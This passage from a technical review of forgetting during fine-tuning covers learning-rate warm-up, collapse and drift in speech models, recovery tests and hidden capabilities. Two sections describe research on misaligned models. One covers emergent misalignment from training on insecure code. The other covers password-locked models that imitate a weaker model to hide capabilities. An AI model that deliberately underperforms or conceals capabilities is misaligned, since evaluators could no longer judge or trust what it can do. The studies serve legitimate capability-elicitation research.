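Many fine-tuning runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value, η. If the rise is linear and takes *W* steps, the learning rates of the first *t* warm-up steps add up to η*t*(*t* + 1)/(2*W*). With a 20-step warm-up, the sum after five steps is 0.75η instead of the 5η it would be without a warm-up, and it doesn't reach 5η until step 14. A trough that depends on how far the weights have moved could then fall between the checkpoints at steps 10 and 16. Dense sampling should therefore continue for about ten steps after the warm-up. In this example, that means evaluating every step from 0 to 30 and then steps 32, 64, 128,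 256 and 391, for a total of 36 evaluations.

There is little evidence that warm-up also prevents the trough. Patil and colleagues compared warm-up with their smoothing method on a small image network. Warm-up worked about as well as smoothing when each new task scrambled the pixels in a new way, but it had little effect when each task reassigned the labels. These results are for accuracy on the new tasks, so they don't show what happened to accuracy on the old ones.

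Another of their experiments suggests that warm-up doesn't prevent lasting loss. They took a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on pictures in other styles. Every run used warm-up for the first 5% of training. The model ended with 14% accuracy on ImageNet when they switched abruptly, and about 50% when they phased out the ImageNet objective over that same first 5%.

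Performance on the new task can also get worse at the start of fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained language models with 150 million weights on web text and then fine-tuned them on mathematics, code or instructions. The training loss rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, then fell below its starting level. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but led to a lower final loss. Kotha and Liang leave open whether the spike is harmful.

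A freshly started optimizer may contribute. Kotha and Liang reset the optimizer's running averages before fine-tuning, as is common practice. Adam divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. At the first step after a reset, both averages contain only one gradient, so the ratio is close to +1 or −1 for almost every weight, and these weights move by about the full current learning rate even where the gradient is tiny. Kotha and Liang didn't test this explanation, which would require comparing runs with and without the reset.

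Training software already computes the training loss at every step, so a spike is a hint about where to sample more closely. An earlier capability can still decline without a spike, because the training loss measures only the new data.

### Two recent gaps in the record

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their runs had 43 steps. They describe saving a checkpoint every five steps, although most of the steps they report are multiples of four. In two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% and 100% of the insecure-code skill by step 8. At either spacing, only one checkpoint lies between the start and step 8, so it's hard to tell whether the skill grew steadily or arrived within a step or two.

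Their main conclusion, that broad misalignment appeared after most of the coding skill, doesn't depend on the missing steps, but they would have missed a short dip in truthfulness or general ability around step 2. When misalignment seems to start also depends on how many answers are tested. Schreiber and Goldstein used 720 answers per model to find the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly less aligned than one trained on secure code. With fewer answers, a difference must be larger to be significant, so misalignment would have seemed to start later in the same models.

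Patil and colleagues write that their abruptly switched model "rapidly loses ImageNet performance", but they compare scores from the end of training, after 60 passes through the data. The model would end with the same score whether its performance fell to 14% in the first ten steps or declined steadily over all 60 passes. A few ImageNet tests early in training would have distinguished the two.

### What an exact date leaves open

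Even testing after every update shows only when performance drops, not whether the network has lost the underlying knowledge. In the Split-MNIST trough, the network may have lost what it knew about the old digits and relearned it from the replayed examples. De Lange and colleagues think relearning accounts for at least part of the recovery. But the network may also have kept that knowledge and favoured the new digits in its answers for a few dozen steps. Either would produce the same dip and recovery. Unlike the TRACE rebound, this recovery can't be used as evidence of retention, because the old examples are present throughout.

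With several of the other methods, De Lange and colleagues gave each Split-MNIST task its own output layer, so the network could no longer mislabel an old digit as a new one. The trough still appeared, so a simple preference for the new labels can't explain every case. Damage to the shared layers and a temporary mismatch between those layers and the old output layer both remain possible. Telling them apart requires experiments on the network at the bottom of the trough, so it is worth saving the weights there as well as the score.

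## Does an early collapse cause the lasting loss?

If a model's score on an old task collapses within a few steps of fine-tuning and is still below its starting level at the end, the collapse may have caused the lasting loss, or a high learning rate may have caused both. If the learning rate caused both, preventing the collapse would not save the old capability. Telling these explanations apart takes two runs that are as alike as possible, except that only one collapses. Wang and colleagues made such pairs with speech-recognition models. They call the sudden fall "collapse", the quick return "repair", and the slow worsening of an old capability "drift". They conclude that drift can happen without a collapse.

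### Nine runs on five dialects

The three models, Qwen3-ASR, MiMo-Audio and FireRed-LLM, each pass sound through an encoder to a language model, which writes the transcript. Wang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the language model. They used 387 hours of speech, with 50,000 recordings in each of five Chinese dialects (Changsha, Hakka, Minnan, Nanchang and Ningbo). The old capability was transcribing Mandarin, which the training data did not include. They trained each model once at each of three learning rates, with no warm-up.

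The score was the character error rate,

CER = 100 × (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra characters, and *N* is the number of characters in the correct transcript. Extra characters can push the rate above 100%. After three steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Qwen3-ASR transcribed a Hakka sentence of ten characters as twenty characters that repeated the words for "today" and "only", for an error rate of 200%. Wang and colleagues cut off each transcript at twice the correct length, so a model that babbles until the cutoff scores around 200%, while one that writes nothing scores 100%. Neither recognises any speech, so the height of a peak is a poor measure of how much a model has lost.

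| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | Learning rate 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireRed-LLM | Smooth learning, Mandarin almost unchanged | Collapse and repair, lasting Mandarin loss | Persistent failure |
| Qwen3-ASR | Mild collapse and partial repair, slow Mandarin loss | Collapse and repair, lasting Mandarin loss | Persistent failure |
| MiMo-Audio | Mild collapse and partial repair, slow Mandarin loss | Collapse without repair | Persistent failure |

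FireRed-LLM and Qwen3-ASR ended with about the same dialect error at 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁵, but did worse on Mandarin at 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³, errors fell only somewhat from their early peak, and at step 150 Qwen3-ASR still output strings of one repeated character for some recordings.

FireRed-LLM had neither a collapse nor a lasting loss at the lowest learning rate, and had both at the middle one. The collapse may have caused the loss, but the higher learning rate alone could also explain it. If internal states decay in these models as Luo and colleagues found in theirs, with a time to decay proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, then 391 steps at 10⁻⁴ cause as much decay as 39,100 steps at 10⁻⁵. The run at the lower rate may have ended before the decay became visible.

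### What the loss curve missed

The loss on held-out recordings barely reflected how severe the early collapse was. In the runs at 10⁻³, the loss rose briefly, fell quickly and ended at more than twice the level of the successful runs. The final loss therefore distinguished failed runs from successful ones, but someone watching only the loss could have missed that a model had stopped transcribing speech for several steps.

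Part of the reason is probably that the two scores are computed differently. For the loss, the software supplies the correct text up to each character and checks the model's prediction of the next one. For the error rate, the model continues from its own output, so a wrong word early on can lead it into a loop that the correct text would have broken. The held-out recordings were also all in dialect, so the loss didn't measure performance on Mandarin.

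Wang and colleagues looked for a better warning sign in the gradients. At each step they computed one gradient per dialect and measured how evenly the total squared size of the five was spread over independent directions. If *p*ₖ is the share in direction *k*, the effective number of directions is

*D* = 1/Σ *p*ₖ²,

which is 1 when a single direction has everything and 5 when all five have equal shares. In successful runs, *D* rose quickly and stayed close to 5. In failed runs it stayed low for long periods or kept fluctuating. This describes the outcome well but is less useful as a forecast, since some of the runs that later recovered also started with an uneven spread.

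### Exchanging layers in the first ten steps

To find where in the network the collapse happened, Wang and colleagues built hybrids of the original model and each checkpoint from steps 1 to 10. A forward hybrid takes its first *n* layers from the original and the rest from the checkpoint. A reverse hybrid does the opposite. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM have 28 layers, so testing every value of *n* in both directions at ten checkpoints took 560 tests per run.

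If a damaged checkpoint works again when its first 12 layers are replaced with those from the original model, the changes in those layers contributed to the failure. Reverse hybrids, which put fine-tuned layers into the original model, show at what depth those layers bring the errors back.

Near the peak of a repairable collapse, the hybrids' error rate depended strongly on where the two models joined. The depth of the worst mismatch varied between models and from step to step. By step 10, when the models were recovering, the profiles were generally smoother and the hybrids worked better. At 10⁻³, the mismatch covered most of the network.

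A profile can change between checkpoints even if speech recognition hasn't moved from one set of layers to another, because the lower layers of one checkpoint may no longer work with the upper layers of the other. Suppose the lower layers pass on a syllable in slot A and its tone in slot B, and the upper layers read them from there. If fine-tuning swaps the slots in both sets of layers, the complete model transcribes as well as before, but both hybrids fail because they confuse syllables with tones. In both checkpoints, the lower layers still identify the sounds and the upper layers still choose the characters.

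Training can change a network's internal states a great deal for reasons unrelated to the task. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, trained two text models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. On a scale where 0 means that the models' internal states have the same structure and 1 means that they have no linear relationship, the two models were 0.497 apart. These runs were far longer than ten steps, so the figure doesn't carry over to the speech models, but it shows why a difference between checkpoints needs a baseline.

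Layers can sometimes be exchanged between models with a common ancestor. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes an established technique for combining two fine-tuned models by moving a block of layers from one to the other. But a working hybrid doesn't prove that the two models compute the same thing. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that testing only whether one network can use another's internal states may miss real differences between them.

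The profiles are also limited as evidence about forgetting, because Wang and colleagues tested the hybrids on dialect recordings. The profiles show the depths at which dialect recognition was disrupted, but not whether Mandarin recognition broke down at the same depths.

### Steering around the collapse

The central experiment uses two runs that start from the same original model. The first, called the teacher, trains normally and collapses. The second, called the student, keeps its weights fixed while the teacher makes its first ten updates, numbered 0 to 9. The student then receives a copy of the teacher's running gradient averages and step count, but none of its weights.

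From step 10, both models process the same recordings and each computes its own update. The teacher applies its update in full. The student applies a mixture,

student's change = *a* × (student's update) + *b* × (teacher's update),

with weights that follow a fixed schedule:

| Step | *a* (own update) | *b* (teacher's update) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
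| 40 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 55 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| 70 onward | 1 | 0 |

Between steps 10 and 40, *a* and *b* always add up to one eighth, so the student moves slowly while its own updates replace the borrowed ones. After that it speeds up, and from step 70 it trains normally.

Wang and colleagues did this with FireRed-LLM at 10⁻⁴ and with Qwen3-ASR at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. In the two runs at 10⁻⁴, the student avoided the sharp peaks in Mandarin and dialect errors. As its own updates took over, its dialect recognition kept improving, but its Mandarin errors rose again towards the teacher's degraded level. Mandarin recognition got worse without a pronounced collapse, so the collapse was not necessary for the lasting loss.

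The comparison also suggests a possible reason why the teacher's Mandarin error looked roughly stable after the repair. Wang and colleagues think that some repair was still going on and offsetting the drift, which became visible in the student because the student had less to repair. This is plausible, and a score can stay flat in the same way when knowledge falls while access to it improves. But the student's curve shows only that the student drifted, not how much repair was still under way in the teacher.

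### Does the inference hold?

The experiment covers three settings, but only two had a pronounced collapse to avoid. In the third, Qwen3-ASR at 10⁻⁵, Mandarin errors had only a small early peak. All runs used the same random seed. The experiment did not include MiMo-Audio, the model that failed to recover at 10⁻⁴.

The updates the student borrowed from the teacher may have passed on some damage, but probably too little to explain a lasting loss. Under the schedule, they add up to about two full updates, compared with about 339 of the student's own, and the teacher computed them after its worst steps. However, the copied gradient averages did come from the collapse, and they influenced the size of the student's later steps.

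A second experiment avoids this objection because it has no teacher. Wang and colleagues repeated the same three settings with a warm-up over the first 2% of training, about eight steps. For FireRed-LLM at 10⁻⁴, the warm-up removed most of the early spike. For Qwen3-ASR at 10⁻⁴, it made the peak later and lower, and at 10⁻⁵ it made the Mandarin peak later and higher. The final Mandarin error was similar with and without warm-up in all three settings.

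This result suggests not only that a lasting loss can occur without an early collapse, but also that the collapse probably added little to the loss in this setting. If it had added much, FireRed-LLM should have ended with noticeably better Mandarin after a warm-up, and it apparently didn't. Repeated runs would be needed to rule out a modest contribution.

A more direct test would be to train for a few steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, until recognition breaks down, and then continue at 10⁻⁵ to limit the drift. If Mandarin performance ended at the same level as in an ordinary run at 10⁻⁵, the collapse would have caused no additional lasting loss.

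The Mandarin test is also narrow. Its 1,683 recordings, from the third test set of SpeechIO, a collection of Mandarin speech tests, all come from a television programme about football. A model could get worse at footballers' names without getting much worse at Mandarin in general. The dialect recordings are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly or check how the transcribers wrote dialect words. Those transcriptions matter for interpreting the drift, because a model could still recognise Mandarin but make more errors by writing it with characters typical of a dialect. Reading the late Mandarin transcripts would show whether this happened.

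The repair is also hard to interpret, because the models were being trained on a closely related task throughout. Mandarin and the dialects share a writing system and much of their vocabulary. Qwen (2026), the team that built Qwen3-ASR, lists Minnan, Wu (which includes the Ningbo dialect) and the dialects of Hunan and Jiangxi (the provinces of Changsha and Nanchang) among those the model already supported. Training on dialects could therefore have retaught the model whatever it had lost for both dialects and Mandarin. The repair's speed suggests that the model did not relearn everything, since ten steps contain only about ten hours of speech. But the frozen encoder kept its knowledge of sounds, and without a control that never had the capability, nobody knows how fast a fresh language model would learn to use that knowledge.

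### Collapse and drift in other models

Other experiments separate the same processes without this complication. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new people. They split the possible answers to each question into two lists. One group of the original people, group A, had answers from the first list, and all the new people had answers from the second. The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model could not have relearned those facts from the new data, because the answers were arbitrary and the data contained nothing about group A.

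The collapse came from what the new facts had in common. Questions about home towns look much the same for people in the new facts and people in the old ones, so when the model first learned to answer from the second list, the change affected both. It shifted the internal states for all the old questions in the same direction. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the model's output scores for the old facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This supports separating the collapse from the slow decline in a different way than the student run does, because the subtraction corrects saved checkpoints while the student run changes training itself.

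Palit and colleagues also offer an explanation of repair. The model's normalization layer fixes the size of each internal state, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. At first this helps, because the model's predictions about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned the individual facts, the shift gets in the way and training reverses it. In a simplified model without normalization, recall never recovered. In the full model, varying the learning rate and batch size changed the number of steps to the bottom of the collapse by a factor of three, but the bottom always came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Progress on the new task may therefore predict the timing of a trough better than steps or summed learning rates.

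Luo and colleagues did the opposite of the student run. They kept the early fall but stopped the drift by adding a pull towards the original weights during fine-tuning. Their model stopped producing the deleted expressions as quickly as before, but it could keep its internal representation of them. The two interventions were made on very different models, but together they make it hard to treat the early fall and the slow loss as a single process.

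But an early collapse can also account for most of the lasting loss. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on the manufacturers of real products, and its recall of old facts fell and never recovered. They then removed the largest direction from the total change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not. In a matching run on invented people, recall had recovered without this intervention. Palit and colleagues think the results differ because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways.

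The speech models that never recovered might be similar cases. Qwen3-ASR's published transcripts from the lowest point of its repairable collapse contain nearly the same few words for recordings in three dialects, which a shift common to all inputs could produce. Removing the largest direction of change from the failed checkpoints, at 10⁻³ and in MiMo-Audio at 10⁻⁴, would show whether such a shift had happened there and never reversed.

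## What does it prove if retraining brings a capability back?

A model may score low because it has lost its old answers or because it has stopped giving them. Retraining can often distinguish the two, because a model that has kept most of a capability should need much less training to show it again than a model that never had it would need to learn it. Zheng and colleagues call such experiments recovery, and Jain and colleagues call theirs reverse fine-tuning. Ebbinghaus used the same logic when he studied how lists of nonsense syllables are relearned. The meaning of a positive result depends on how the model was retrained.

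### Running the test

A recovery test has five steps:

1. Copy a checkpoint at which the old score is low.
2. Divide the old task's examples into one set for retraining and a held-out set for scoring.
3. Retrain the copy on the first set, scoring it on the held-out set every few steps.
4. Give a never-learned control the same retraining, at the same learning rate.
5. Count the steps that each model needs to reach a score chosen in advance.

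If *n* is that number of steps, the benefit of having once had the capability is

savings = 1 − *n*(checkpoint)/*n*(control).

Suppose the capability is French, the target is 80% on held-out sentences, and the control reaches it after 2,000 steps. A checkpoint that needs 100 steps has savings of 0.95, so it kept nearly everything that makes French quick to learn. A later checkpoint that needs 1,500 steps has savings of 0.25. Savings of zero mean no head start, and savings can be negative if fine-tuning has left the weights hard to train. If the control had instead failed to reach the target within the budget of 5,000 steps, the first checkpoint's savings would be at least 0.98.

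The control should differ from the checkpoint only in never having had the capability. For French, that means a model with the same architecture, English pretraining and later fine-tuning. A network with random weights is a poor substitute because it would have to learn what a sentence is before it could learn French, so almost any checkpoint would learn French much faster. A proper control requires a second pretraining run, which is cheap for a small research model and very expensive for a large one.

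### Why the held-out half matters

In the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues avoided this by retraining each checkpoint with one pass through the questions about half of the people from the original training, then scoring it on the other half. Accuracy after retraining was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the 150-step collapse and still 96% after 62,500 steps of training on new people.

A score of 100% on the people used for retraining would have meant nothing, because the retraining data contained their answers. For the held-out people, retraining could teach only the form of an answer and the list of possible ones. The data has 67,200 possible birthdays, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, all drawn at random, so a model that had learned only these lists would get about 0.4% of those five questions right. The sixth question, the city where the person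 works, is easier to guess because employers can share a city, but it can't raise the average anywhere near 96%. The checkpoint must therefore have contained the links between names and answers before retraining. This means that *K*, the share of answers a model retains, was at least about 0.96 even at the end.

Recovered accuracy is a more useful measure than savings here. A control without the facts would never reach the target, so every checkpoint that did reach it would have the same savings of 1.

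Zheng and colleagues use the term spurious forgetting for a fall in performance that leaves the knowledge in place. Under their formal definition, the loss on the old task must rise significantly, and some change to the model, made using data that shares no knowledge with that task, must be able to bring the loss back to its original value. Taken strictly, a recovery to 96% fails this test, so it makes more sense to treat retention as a matter of degree. A single successful retraining run proves that such a change exists, but a failed run rules out only the method it used.

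### How far the biography result reaches

The retraining was long. Zheng and colleagues give the number of people in the first question-answering stage as 100,000 in one place and 50,000 in another. At six questions per person, half of that data is 300,000 or 150,000 questions. With their fine-tuning batch size of 48, one pass takes about 6,250 or 3,125 steps, which is 20 to 40 times as long as the collapse. This doesn't weaken the argument for retention, since questions about other people can't teach the model Emley's birthday. But the experiment gives little evidence about how much retraining is needed to bring the capability back. Retraining on 100 people, then 1,000, then 10,000 would show that.

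Zheng and colleagues scored the collapse on first tokens and the recovery on complete answers, so the two can be compared directly only at the end of training on the new task. At that point, ordinary fine-tuning had left 11% of complete answers correct, and retraining raised this to 96%.

Their model had also learned the facts unusually well. Pretraining covered about 3.9 billion tokens of text made from 500,000 short biographies, so the model was trained on each biography dozens of times. A real language model may have been trained on an obscure fact only once or twice, and a fact learned that weakly could be easier to destroy. The biographies also have nothing in common except their format, whereas real facts support and contradict one another.

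Within this small world, the result is fairly robust. It held when the new questions asked for two attributes at once, and when Zheng and colleagues trained on five new groups of people in sequence. The collapse was not pronounced when each new group had only 20 or 200 people, probably because the model could learn so few facts with small changes to its weights. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the AdamW optimizer, it came after about 200, 600 and 1,000 steps at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 0.0010, 0.0006 and 0.0005, which differ by at most a factor of two. This roughly fits what Luo and colleagues found, that the time to suppression is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

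Outside the biographies, the evidence for spurious forgetting is more indirect. Zheng and colleagues also taught models series of facts and concepts, and found that freezing the bottom layers often reduced the drop in performance. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned ten sets of edited facts, freezing one layer after the first set raised final accuracy from 62% to 71%. But this doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have lost the facts themselves or only its access to them, because freezing weights could protect either.

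### Did the first steps undo the old training?

Zheng and colleagues tried to explain the collapse by comparing the directions in which training moved the weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted its values at the start of a stretch of training from those at the end, and found the directions that account for 99% of the variance in that change. They averaged the angles between the directions from one stretch and the space spanned by those from another. An angle near 0° means both stretches changed the matrix within the same space, and one near 90° means they changed it in unrelated ways.

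The first 150 training steps on new people moved the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-answering stage. Later steps moved them in a different space, especially in the bottom layers and the input embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first steps undid the model's training in how to answer questions about the old people, and that the later steps taught it the new facts and a new way of answering.

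The angles alone can't establish this, because a step forward and a step back along the same line span the same space and so have an angle of 0° between them. The loss gives better evidence. Moving the weights in the direction of the first 150 steps sharply raised the loss on the old questions while lowering it on the new ones. This shows that the early steps did harm, but not that they retraced the earlier training. A small angle can also result from the size of the subspaces alone. In the 768-dimensional space here, a random direction is typically about 60° from a subspace of 192 dimensions but only about 30° from one of 576. Two unrelated changes would therefore seem to share a space if each was spread over enough directions.

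Zheng and colleagues also tried to block the harmful movement. They repeated the start of training ten times, averaged the directions in which the weights moved, and retrained with movement in that average direction removed. Accuracy on the old questions ended at 13% at best, compared with 11% for ordinary fine-tuning. The ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.4, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions would score close to 0. They were related, but too different for one average to represent them all.

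Freezing the bottom layers worked better. With seven layers frozen and training stopped once the model had learned the new people, it kept 44% of its old accuracy. Mixing in 20% of the old data preserved 77%. The bottom layers therefore matter, but they can't be the whole explanation.

*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025), by contrast, argues that new training disturbs mainly the output layer and the first three to five tokens of an answer. If so, retraining the output layer alone should repair the damage. The paper attributes the emphasis on the output layer to Zheng and colleagues, but their measurements point to the bottom layers. One could settle the matter by retraining only the output layer of the biography checkpoints and testing them on the held-out people.

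### The theory of orthogonal updates

Zheng and colleagues add a mathematical argument for why a change in the weights may leave knowledge intact. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *W* to produce *Y* = *WX*, and fine-tuning adds a change Δ*W* such that

*W*ᵀΔ*W* = 0.

The output then shifts by Δ*Y* = Δ*WX*, and *Y*ᵀΔ*Y* = *X*ᵀ*W*ᵀΔ*WX* = 0. The shift is at right angles to everything the layer used to produce, so ignoring the new directions would recover the old output exactly. For example, if the layer used to encode a birth date along one axis and now also outputs something along another, the date is still encoded along the first. The model may still answer wrongly, because later layers use both axes.

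For a stack of *L* layers, Zheng and colleagues show that the total shift in the output is at most

*L*ε(1 + δ)^(*L* − 1) ‖*X*⁰‖,

where δ limits the size of each layer's weights, ε limits the size of each change, and ‖*X*⁰‖ is the size of the original input. Shifts accumulate from the bottom of the network upward, which is their reason for freezing the bottom layers.

The assumptions are demanding because they require each layer to be a linear map added to its own input, with no attention or nonlinear steps, and both the weights and their changes to be small. The condition *W*ᵀΔ*W* = 0 can hold exactly only if *W* leaves some output directions unused, and a full-rank square matrix leaves none. The condition also concerns the angle between a change and the weights, whereas the measured angles are between two changes.

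A more serious problem is that the near-orthogonal updates came after step 150, when the old score had already collapsed and was rising slightly. During the collapse, the updates stayed close to the old space. The theory also predicts that the internal states will move little along their main direction of variation. Zheng and colleagues saw almost no movement between the start and end of the new task, but they saw a significant shift between steps 100 and 150. The recovery result doesn't depend on the theory, which shows how knowledge could survive a long run of fine-tuning but doesn't explain why performance fell when it did.

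### Wrappers around old skills

Jain and colleagues had used retraining for the same purpose in 2023, along with two methods for examining the network's internals. They pretrained a transformer with about 3 million weights to count the letters a, b and c in strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only b. When every string in the fine-tuning data contained exactly one more b than a, the model could answer correctly every time with a wrapper that added one to its count of a.

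If only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining were for b, the model usually learned this shortcut and failed on strings where the pattern didn't hold. If examples of counting b were common, it improved its existing skill instead, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues calculated which neurons most increased the loss on counting a's, and deleted them. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons considerably improved the model's counting of a's and lowered its score on counting b's. The search used the correct answers for the old task, but a choice of 15 neurons to delete contains far too little information to teach a network to count.

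Probes supported the same conclusion. A linear probe could usually read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's internal states, with much the same pattern across layers as in the original model. This shows that the model still computed the count, or something from which the count is easy to derive, even when its answer was wrong.

The control in the retraining test was a model that had learned to count b but never a. It needed 4,500 steps to count a perfectly. Fine-tuned models for which b had been common in pretraining needed between 100 and 1,000 steps, for savings of 0.98 to 0.78. Those for which b had been rare, where the wrapper was most likely, needed about 3,000 steps, for savings of only 0.33. The 0.33 is probably too low because the comparison used the control's best setting. The control succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates, while the fine-tuned models also recovered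 at the lower one. Still, savings were lowest in the case that best illustrates the wrapper, and the pruning result is better evidence for it than the retraining result.

Jain and colleagues also trained models to give wrong answers, such as reporting the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Even these models relearned the correct answers faster than the controls.

### Deleting twists from children's stories

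A second set of experiments used language models with 91 million weights, trained to write children's stories from instructions that could ask for features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then retrained them on stories that all had twists. The control was a model whose pretraining data had no stories with twists. A classifier with 92% accuracy judged whether each generated story contained a twist.

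They tried three ways of deleting the skill. The first was to train the model further on stories without twists. The second also paired some of these stories with the instruction to write a twist, so the model learned to ignore that instruction. The third instead paired the instruction with stories that contain foreshadowing. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

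| Method of deletion | Before retraining (%) | After 30 steps (%) | After 300 steps (%) | After 3,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only stories without twists | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Instruction ignored | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Instruction moved to foreshadowing | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control that never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Two of these models hadn't lost the skill, since they still wrote twists in 44% and 31% of their stories. Two of the three models fine-tuned at the lower rate hadn't lost it either, since they started at 69% and 50%. Only the models trained to ignore the instruction started at the control's level of 12%, so only they give a fair test of recovery.

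For the model in the second row, the savings depend heavily on the target. It passed 50% within 30 steps, while the control needed more than 300, so its savings were at least 0.9. With a target of 75%, both models reached it between steps 300 and 3,000, so the savings could be anywhere from below zero to 0.9. A recovery test should therefore report the whole retraining curve, or at least the savings for several targets.

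The percentages are also noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on just 16 stories. In that case, the gap between 56% and 31% after 30 steps is four stories and could easily be chance. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence because it uses every token. Within 30 to 300 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models reached a loss that the control never matched.

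Probes trained to tell whether a story had a twist worked almost as well on the fine-tuned models as on the original. This shows that the fine-tuned models could still recognise a twist, which is necessary but not sufficient for writing one on purpose.

### When the old skill did not return

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities, but they limit this claim to the low learning rates common in fine-tuning. Their evidence for it is weaker at a higher rate. In the counting models, probe accuracy dropped when they combined the higher rate with a pretraining set in which b was rare. In the story models, the higher rate removed somewhat more of the information about twists.

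The clearest case of retraining failing to restore a capability came in a transformer whose weights were set by a program rather than trained, so its method of counting a's was known exactly. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, retraining at a very low rate of 0.0001 brought the skill back, but after fine-tuning at 0.1, retraining at 0.001 did not. The model's attention still went to the a's in the string after fine-tuning at 0.01, but the pattern was distorted after fine-tuning at 0.1. This makes the failure to recover more convincing as a sign of removal.

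Later work supports the main idea but shows that duration matters as well as learning rate. The biography experiment found that knowledge also survived in a larger model. Palit and colleagues restored most of the facts that OLMo 2 1B had lost by removing one direction of change from each weight matrix, without any retraining that could have retaught them. Luo and colleagues found that French returned immediately after short fine-tuning on English but much less readily after a long run. The claim that "fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities" therefore describes moderate fine-tuning fairly well, but becomes less reliable with longer training and higher learning rates.

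### Capabilities hidden on purpose

When an ordinary fine-tuned model no longer shows a capability, nobody knows in advance whether the capability is still there, so it's hard to tell how often a recovery test is wrong. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding capabilities deliberately. They fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. If a model performs well with the password, the capability must exist. Researchers can then retrain the model without the password and see whether the capability returns.

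A few good demonstrations were often enough to fully bring out a capability that researchers had hidden behind a password. Retraining on one task could also unlock others, even some hidden behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for its own attempts, often worked too, but less dependably. Retraining therefore detects a hidden capability reliably when the demonstrations are good, but a negative result is harder to trust when they are poor or missing.

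This success may not carry over fully to accidental losses. The training that installs the lock also has the model practise the capability whenever the password is present, which protects it from decay. A model trained only on English for thousands of steps gets no such practice in French. Password-locked models therefore show how well the test detects a capability that has been suppressed, or relocated to a known condition, but not how well it detects one that has partly decayed.

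Jain and colleagues produced something similar to a password without deliberately training the model to require one. In one version of the counting task, they pretrained the model with three different tokens that all meant "count". The first appeared with a, b and c, and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using only the first token. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when prompted with that token but counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided that b had been common in pretraining. Anyone who tested only the first token would have concluded that the model could no longer count a's.

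### Cheap recovery, failed recovery

If a little retraining brings a capability back, that is good evidence that fine-tuning didn't remove it, but it doesn't show whether the capability was suppressed or relocated. Suppose the model's middle layers looked up birth dates before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have left that lookup in place but made the last layers overwrite its result, in which case a little retraining can stop the overwriting. Or later layers may have taken over the lookup but respond only to half-finished sentences, and a little retraining can connect them to direct questions. In either case, the model would recover in a few steps and score near 100% on people left out of the retraining data.

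Inspecting the model after it recovers doesn't establish where the capability was either, because retraining changes the network. Retraining may create a new route to the old information, or rebuild the original route from parts that had moved. Researchers therefore have to examine the checkpoint before they retrain it.

Retraining can fail to bring back a capability because the retraining itself was bad. Zheng and colleagues found an example while comparing optimizers. Their pretrained model already stored every fact in the biographies and only had to learn to answer questions about them. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or lower, its training loss had not fallen after 10,000 steps. With AdamW, it learned the task at a learning rate 20 times lower. Anyone who had used stochastic gradient descent at those learning rates to test for recovery would have wrongly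 concluded that the facts were gone.

Running the same retraining on a model known to have the capability can guard against this mistake. That model could be a password-locked model, or the pretrained model before it has learned the question format. If the retraining can't bring out its answers, then failure on a fine-tuned checkpoint is no evidence of removal. If the retraining works on that model but fails on the checkpoint, removal becomes more likely, though other learning rates and examples are still worth trying.

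## Can a change of reasoning style look like a lost capability?

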